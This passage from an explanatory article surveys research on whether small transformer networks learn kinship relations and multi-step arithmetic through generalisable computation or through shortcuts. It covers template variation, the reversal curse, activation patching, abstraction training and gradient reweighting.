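Pashby could be fairly sure that "wug" was new to his models, but he could not list the ordinary kinship sentences in their pre-training data. With a small network trained from scratch, researchers can vary the number of wordings, measure the effect, and examine the network's internal activity to find out how it reaches its answers.

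### One group of people in ten versions

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on computer-generated paragraphs. Each paragraph describes three invented people and states their jobs, one relation and its inverse (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), and one symmetric relation in both directions (friend, brother or spouse).

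There are four ways to state a relation between two people:

- [A] is the father of [B].
- [A] serves as [B]'s father.
- [A] acts in the role of father to [B].
- [A] holds the relation of father to [B].

For each group of people, a program writes several versions of the paragraph. It picks one of the four forms at random for each such sentence, then shuffles the sentences. The researchers call the number of versions per group the "number of templates", but even with one version per group, the network is trained on all four forms because the forms vary between groups.

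The test uses new names. The prompt states one fact, and the network has to complete the matching one, as in "[A] holds the relation of father to [B], [B] is the son of". The table shows the percentage of correct completions after training on 10,000 groups.

| Versions per group | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

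Ten versions per group also means ten times as many different paragraphs, so the improvement could come from having more text. However, more text about the same people was not enough when there were only 2,000 groups. Accuracy stayed at 0% even with 100 versions of each, or 200,000 paragraphs. The network that scored 95% and 97% had half as many paragraphs but five times as many groups. To isolate the effect of rewording, researchers could compare the network trained on ten versions of 10,000 groups with one trained on a single version of 100,000 groups.

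The test has two other limits. Its sentences use the same four forms as the training text, so only the names are new. The prompt also names just two people, so a network can answer by copying the other person's name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching may be enough to answer some questions.

The researchers also tested a rule that requires chaining: if A is B's father and B is C's father, A is C's grandfather. Accuracy was near 0% after training on 50,000 groups and 47.6% after 100,000. They treat this jump as a sign that the network was starting to generalise the rule. But such a prompt has to name three people, and a network that guessed between the two possible answers would be right about half the time.

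### New people and remembered people

The researchers also asked about relations that the training text stated in one direction only, such as who A's son is when the text said only that A is B's father. With 2,000 groups, the network got over 95% of these questions right but almost none of the completions about new people. With 200,000 groups, it could handle new people but got fewer than 5% of the reversed questions right. Zhu and colleagues think that the larger number of names exceeded what a network of that size could memorise, and deeper networks did do better.

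A test on familiar people would therefore have misrepresented both networks. The first could answer questions about people in its training data but could not apply the relation to anyone else, while the second could apply the relation but had not memorized the people.

In a run with 20,000 groups, the network's accuracy on new people jumped to nearly 100% around the twentieth pass through the training text, before it improved on questions that required it to remember particular people. Other studies found the opposite order. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks memorised first and generalised later. Researchers call this delayed and often sudden generalisation *grokking*.

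The two findings may be compatible. In Zhu and colleagues' completion test, the prompt supplies the fact, so the network only needs to have learned how "father" relates to "son". Their memory test requires it to recall one person among thousands. Memorisation may have come later because the network had so much to memorise.

### Four wordings with the same word order

All four forms for stating a relation put A before B. After training on "A is the father of B", the networks did much better on "A is the father of who?" than on "Who is the father of B?" Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*. The gap was similar for relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, so Zhu and colleagues attribute it mainly to word order.

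Jobs appeared both before and after names, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef", and the networks did about equally well on questions in either direction. This suggests that varied wording helps when it includes the kind of variation the test requires. The comparison is confounded, because there were only 300 jobs but up to a million possible names.

### Following a calculation through the layers

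A high score on new problems doesn't show how a network solves them. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, using problems with no ordinary language. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch on chains of sums such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", and asked for the value of the last letter. Numbers wrap around at 23, and the network has to answer without writing out any steps.

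The training problems had one to five steps, always in the order of the calculation. The network solved 100% of new problems of these lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

To find out how it did this, Lin and colleagues used *activation patching*, which takes three runs. The network first processes the original problem and then an altered one, for example with a different first number. In the third run, it processes the original again, but the researchers replace a small part of its internal activity with the corresponding part from the altered run. They measure how far this lowers the network's score for the original right answer:

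patching effect = (original score − patched score) / original score

If the score falls from 10 to 4, the effect is 0.6, so that part of the network's activity matters for the answer. An unchanged score gives an effect of zero.

The effects were concentrated at the end of each step and appeared in deeper layers for later steps. This fits a network that works out one result after another, but it could also fit one that carries all the numbers along and combines them at the end. To separate these possibilities, the researchers altered the first two steps in different ways:

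| First two steps | Value of d |
|---|---|
| a=4+6, d=a+5 (original) | 15 |
| a=4+1, d=a+10 | 15 |
| a=4+1, d=a+4 | 9 |

If the network stores the value of d and uses it in the next step, then replacing the first row's activity after the second step with the second row's should barely affect the answer, but replacing it with the third row's should disrupt it. Lin and colleagues found this pattern. If the network had just carried all the numbers along, both replacements should have affected the answer.

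They also limited how many earlier tokens each token could draw on. Each step takes up six tokens. When every token could draw only on itself and the five before it, the network could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered rapidly once it could also use the result of the previous step. Together, these interventions are strong evidence that the network calculated step by step.

### A shortcut from more varied training

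Lin and colleagues then trained networks on the same kind of problem with the steps in random order. These networks became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The researchers concluded that the networks combined the numbers directly without working out the intermediate results.

In the invented example "a=1+2, b=a+9, c=b+4", c is 16, and a network can get this by adding 1, 2, 9 and 4 in any order. If the middle step is instead "b=9−a", c is 10. A network that combines the numbers using only the signs in front of them still outputs 16, because it doesn't apply the minus sign to the whole value of a. Lin and colleagues report the same weakness in leading language models of early 2025 when the models answered without written steps.

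In this experiment, the network trained on a fixed order calculated step by step, while the shortcut developed in training on varied orders. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, summarises the result differently, as a shortcut that works for a fixed template and collapses when the order becomes random.

This complicates the idea that more variety in training discourages shortcuts. Shuffling made the proper method harder, because the network had to find the next step as well as calculate it, all within 12 layers. Training tends to favour the simpler of two rules that fit the data, and here the simpler rule still worked on many problems. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested networks that had to chain two, three or four facts without writing anything down. They found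 that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain, while the training data needed grows exponentially. A reasoning model can avoid part of this problem by writing down each result before it continues.

### Information in a network trained on family stories

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned networks on several tasks, including CLUTRR's family stories, and estimated how much information each layer's activity contains about the next word of the answer. Roughly, the estimate is high when examples that produce similar activity also have similar answers.

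The estimate usually rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and fell towards the end. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model fine-tuned on CLUTRR, the average attention to kinship-related words peaked at 0.024 in layer 18 and was 0.011 in the last layer. Chang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the middle layers hold information that generalises, while the last layers specialise in patterns memorised from the training data.

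The evidence for this is accuracy on an arithmetic task, with an answer read out after each layer of a 12-layer network. In the unfamiliar problems, the numbers wrap around at a different point.

| Read out after | Estimated information | Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.019 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| Layer 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

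The last two layers greatly improved performance on familiar problems and slightly reduced it on unfamiliar ones, which fits the interpretation. But the information estimate was about the same after layer 6, when every answer was wrong, as after layer 12, when the network was most accurate overall. So the estimate can't be a direct measure of how much information the network can use to answer.

The researchers also froze the networks' weights and trained only a multiplier for each layer's contribution. The multipliers gave the final layers less weight when trained on unfamiliar data than when trained on familiar data. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence that the layers play different roles than the estimate is, but it doesn't identify what any layer computes.

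### Relational computation or a bundle of heuristics

None of the CLUTRR findings distinguish a network that tracks who is related to whom from one that, like the counting system, counts "son" and "daughter" and ignores how the relations are arranged. Both networks need to attend to kinship words and would build up information about the answer before the output.

A *probe*, usually a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, has the same weakness. If it can recover the fact that Alice is Jim's daughter, the fact is present in some form, but the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the fact, but its value depends on what is altered. The counting system also has an intermediate result, a count of two parent-child links, and changing that count would change its answer too.

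For family stories, researchers could therefore use two stories that contain the same kinship words but arrange the people differently. In the first, Jim has a daughter, Alice, who has a son, Bob. In the second, Alice and Bob are Jim's daughter and son, so Alice is Bob's sister. The question after each story is how Alice is related to Bob. If a network tracks relations, patching the activity that represents the arrangement from the second story into the first should change its answer from "mother" to "sister". Patching the count in the counting system would not change its answer, because the count is the same in both stories.

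Researchers could also copy the network's activity while it processes one wording and insert it while the network processes another. If activity from the station story had the same effect in the phone-call story, the network would probably represent the relation in a form that doesn't depend on either story's wording. Accuracy can't provide this evidence, because a network with a separate heuristic for each template could get both stories right.

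Even then, the result would cover only the stories used. Lin and colleagues ran their patching experiments on 100 randomly selected problems at a time. A network can calculate properly on some problems and rely on a heuristic for others. Pan and colleagues describe a study of chained factual questions that found an internal representation of the intermediate person or thing when models reasoned properly, but not when a direct association supplied the answer. When the researchers removed questions with such associations, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

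### Training on abstract versions

Researchers can train a model on problems with the incidental details removed instead of adding more wordings. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) do this for school mathematics in *AbstRaL*. In an invented example, "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pens" becomes "Mia buys x boxes of y pens", and the solution becomes x × y. A program can then put the numbers back and calculate the answer.

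The model has to learn to produce the abstract version itself. Gao and colleagues found that training it to imitate examples often led to abstractions that did not match the original problem, and that reinforcement learning worked better. They report that the method significantly reduced the drop in accuracy on altered school problems and helped on other reasoning tasks. The alterations they target are new numbers, new names and distracting clauses, which test the model's dependence on particular details more than its ability to handle a rewritten sentence.

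Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, apply a similar idea to relations. Their models receive a stream of short texts about real people and things. For each text, a program also makes a copy with the names masked, and the first update gives equal weight to the errors on both:

loss = 0.5 × loss on masked text + 0.5 × loss on original text

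Up to four further updates use only the original. Each test question is about a relation that the text left out. The table shows the percentage of these relations that the models got right with ordinary training, the new method, and *replay*, which mixes stored earlier examples into training.

| Model | Ordinary training | Replay | Masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.3 | 38.4 | 40.9 |
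| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.8 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 55.7 | 63.7 | 65.6 |

The method raised SmolLM's score by about 10 points but the Qwen models' scores by only about half a point. In 40% of the relation patterns, the missing relation did not follow logically from the others under the researchers' rules, so the scores measure more than inference. In a control experiment, Rahmati and colleagues combined masked sentences that did not belong together. The smaller Qwen model then scored 39.0%, worse than with ordinary training, so extra training on masked text was not enough by itself.

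Masking names is suited to preventing a model from relying on learned facts about particular people, as in the royal family example. It would not remove the phrase system's shortcut, because the telltale phrase would still be in the text.

Rahmati and colleagues ran one test with very different wording. They collected stories that illustrate the same proverb through different people and events, and asked the smaller Qwen model to choose between two endings. On new stories for proverbs used in training, accuracy was 61.4% with the method and 60.9% without it (chance is 50%). This 0.5-point difference is little evidence that the method helps with new wording.

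### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and adjust how much the network learns from each example. Training uses the *gradient* to determine how to change a network's weights to reduce its error. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradient separately for each training example and look for two signs of a shortcut.

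The first is *alignment*, written A, which compares the example's gradient with the average gradient on a separate set of problems where the shortcut does not determine the answer. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The second is *answer concentration*, written R, which is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer rather than the written steps. With the researchers' settings, the score and the resulting weight are:

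shortcut score = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3 × shortcut score)

An example with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 has a score of 0 and keeps its full weight of 1. One with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so its weight is e^(−1.8), or about 0.17.

A second procedure, *gradient surgery*, changes the direction of the update. It shrinks the part that comes from the answer and, for poorly aligned examples, removes the part that lies along the gradient from the separate problems. This makes sense when A is negative, because that part would worsen performance on those problems. But the formula applies whenever A is below 0.3, so it also removes that part when A is small and positive and the part would help.

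Cao and colleagues tested the method on a network with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the network has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5, and 70% of the training examples follow it. The table shows averages over the three tasks, in per cent, for problems where the shortcut gives the right answer and problems where it gives the wrong one.

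| Training | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Reweighting only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The combined gain is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The researchers searched 80 combinations of settings, and the ones they chose scored 87.6% and 74.2%. The method also used 500 extra problems that followed only the true rule. Training directly on those problems would be a useful comparison, since they contain the information needed to reject the shortcut.

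Cao and colleagues' tests changed numerical values, not sentences, although they claim that their method makes models robust to new phrasing. To apply the method to family stories, researchers would need a separate set of stories in which telltale phrases do not predict the answer. Because the wordings in that set would influence training, the final test would need different wordings.

### When rewordings become training data

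Each remedy makes a rewording test harder to interpret if the training includes the same kind of variation as the test. Suppose a phrase system stores one telltale phrase from each training template, and each phrase has a 3% chance of appearing in a new template with the same answer. If the chances are independent, the system has a 26% chance of finding a usable phrase in the new template after training on ten templates, and a 95% chance after training on 100 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). With 100 templates, it would pass most tests on held-out wordings without tracking any relations.

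Varied training may also have taught the network the relation itself, as Zhu and colleagues argue. A good score on new but similar rewordings fits both explanations.

*There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, by Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, gives an example of training that helps mainly with the variation it targets. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 100,000 logic problems that take at most three steps. For instance, "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid" together imply that Alice is judgmental. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got at least 97% of new problems right, including those generated by the rule-priority and label-priority methods from the SimpleLogic experiments. But moving the single facts to the start of the problem lowered accuracy by up to 14%, and repeating some premises also hurt performance.

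Ariyani and colleagues then varied the position of the single facts in training. The gap between positions narrowed, but the model got worse at three-step label-priority problems. When they instead added repeated premises to the training data, repetition did less harm overall but still hurt performance on the label-priority set. These fine-tuned models all answered without written steps. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model the researchers did not fine-tune, got at least 98% of the original test problems right at every depth.

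Once a model has been trained on many wordings, researchers therefore have to test it by varying something that the training kept fixed. For family stories, that could mean changing one relation, adding irrelevant people or requiring a new combination of rules. Researchers who train a model from scratch can keep an entire kind of variation out of the training data, just as they keep out a template. Those who test a commercial model usually don't know which kinds the developer used.
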